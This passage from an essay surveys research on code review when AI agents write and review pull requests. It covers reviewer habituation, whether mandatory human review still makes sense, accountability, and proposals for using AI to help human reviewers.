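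Users are less satisfied than these figures suggest. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 others for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. In the survey, 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time, and 35% said the comments were inaccurate that often. One interviewee said that some comments sound plausible but make no sense, and that code authors introduce new problems by following them. Even so, 78% thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% thought it had made them worse.

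### What people do when AI reviews too

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared pull requests from AI agents with human-written ones in the same open-source projects. Their counts give these shares:

| | AI-written (9,616) | Human-written (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| Only AI reviewed it | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| A person and an AI reviewed it | 24.4% | 14.3% |
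| Only people reviewed it | 5.7% | 16.5% |

A person took part in reviewing about 30% of AI-written pull requests and about 30% of human-written ones. On the AI-written pull requests, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failing check, compared with 2% on the human-written ones. A count of human comments therefore overstates how much people evaluated the code, because it includes these instructions and many comments that say only "thanks" or "lgtm" (looks good to me). This doesn't prove that people checked AI-written code less, since a person may read the code carefully before giving an instruction.

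Reviewers also seem to become more lenient with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), Yu, Jia and colleagues followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests over about seven months. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Line comments fell from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. In the same projects, the approval rate for human-written pull requests fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

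Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust, because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But reviewers would also approve more and comment less if the agents' code had improved, because they would find fewer problems. The agents received updates during this period, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality, so they can't rule this out.

Other data show the opposite trend. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the share for human-written ones. Both trends could be real if more pull requests get a human review but each review is lighter. For 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who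 had started the agent. Agent-written pull requests get more independent review than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

In a survey by Newman and colleagues, 47% of developers said that since the arrival of AI-written code, they more often did a less thorough review than they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. Most (71%) said their reviews now focus more on design and intent, and 56% found reviewing more draining. Developers who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to AI.

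### Is mandatory human review a dead end?

Some organisations have already taken extreme positions. Newman and colleagues mention StrongDM, a company that tells its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". By contrast, guidelines from OWASP, a software security group, and Debian, an open-source project, require human review of every pull request.

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues that having agents write code and people review all of it is a dead end. Errors in agents' code are hard to see, so reviewers approve code that looks right and passes the tests. The review then delays the work and provides little assurance. Agents can also produce more code at almost no cost, but reviewers can't read any faster. In a shorter essay, Monperrus gives the rule "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker" and also applies it to scientific papers. He would still have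 people approve high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code.

The evidence partly supports Monperrus. At the company studied by He et al., silent approvals multiplied and AI took over much of the reviewing. But Monperrus's claim that agents can replace reviewers relies heavily on benchmarks such as SWE-bench, and METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass SWE-bench's tests. Monperrus proposes requiring several independent AI reviewers to agree, to catch what one misses, but leading models share so many errors that three of them can be worth fewer than two independent judges. Monperrus acknowledges that the writer and the reviewer may share blind spots, and that there is no complete defence against hostile instructions hidden in code.

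His rule also leaves out the option of limiting how much agents produce. *The Final Bottleneck* (Ronacher, 2026) describes Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from anyone it doesn't already trust. A company can likewise stop its agents from opening new pull requests when the review queue is too long. The company would lose some output, but possibly not much finished software, since releases have grown far less than code.

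### Who is accountable?

Ronacher, a software developer, agrees that a machine should review machine-written code first. But he objects that a machine can't be held responsible for the result. As long as people are responsible, he argues, they need to understand what the machine has produced. If the billing fix charges customers the wrong amount, someone has to explain why and repair it.

Requiring human approval doesn't guarantee this understanding, so it isn't enough to meet Ronacher's condition. A reviewer can approve the billing fix after a glance, without understanding it. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 49% said authors are now more often unable to explain their own changes, while 26% said this happens less often.

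A company can also assign responsibility without reviewing every change. At Meta, people can use RADAR for their own code only if they belong to a team's on-call rotation, which responds when something breaks. Ronacher considers whether responsibility could move to the organisation, as it moved from the weaver to the textile factory, but he doesn't see how this would work for software. A factory can replace a bad piece of cloth, but an engineer who has to repair a billing system needs to know how it works.

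The threshold formula leaves out the value of what reviewers learn about the system. If each review teaches the reviewer something that later saves $20, the net cost of the review falls from $50 to $30, and the threshold falls from 5% to 3%. Nobody has a reliable estimate of this value, and it probably varies a lot, since a reviewer learns very little from reading the tenth routine update of the week.

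### Using AI to help the reviewer

Newman and colleagues favour using AI to strengthen human review. They recommend that authors complete a round of AI review before asking a colleague, so that the colleague can concentrate on whether the change is a good idea. They also recommend that tools show what the author intended and which parts of the change are risky. Of the measures not specific to AI review, developers most often rated self-review by the author and a better explanation of the change's purpose as the most helpful. These are opinions, and nobody measured whether either measure reduces defects.

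AI assistance can also make human reviewers less effective. Newman and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that directing reviewers' attention can make them worse at finding defects on their own. In their survey, 46% of developers worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI. The developers suggested remedies for most problems with AI review, but none for overreliance.

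Reviewers may lose skill as well as attention. Half of those surveyed said code review had become less useful for learning new coding approaches, and 62% said it felt less like mentoring. It is unknown whether they have become worse at finding bugs. The survey covered their experience but didn't test them, and Yu and colleagues measured approvals and comments, which don't show how many bugs reviewers miss.

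A company could test this by planting errors in some of the changes that people review, with safeguards to keep those changes from being merged. Half the reviewers would see the AI's comments first, and half would record their own verdict before seeing them. Repeating the test each year would show whether reviewers are getting worse. That matters even if the judge approves most changes alone, because the company needs skilled people to audit those approvals, and if the auditors miss more errors, the judge will appear to be improving.
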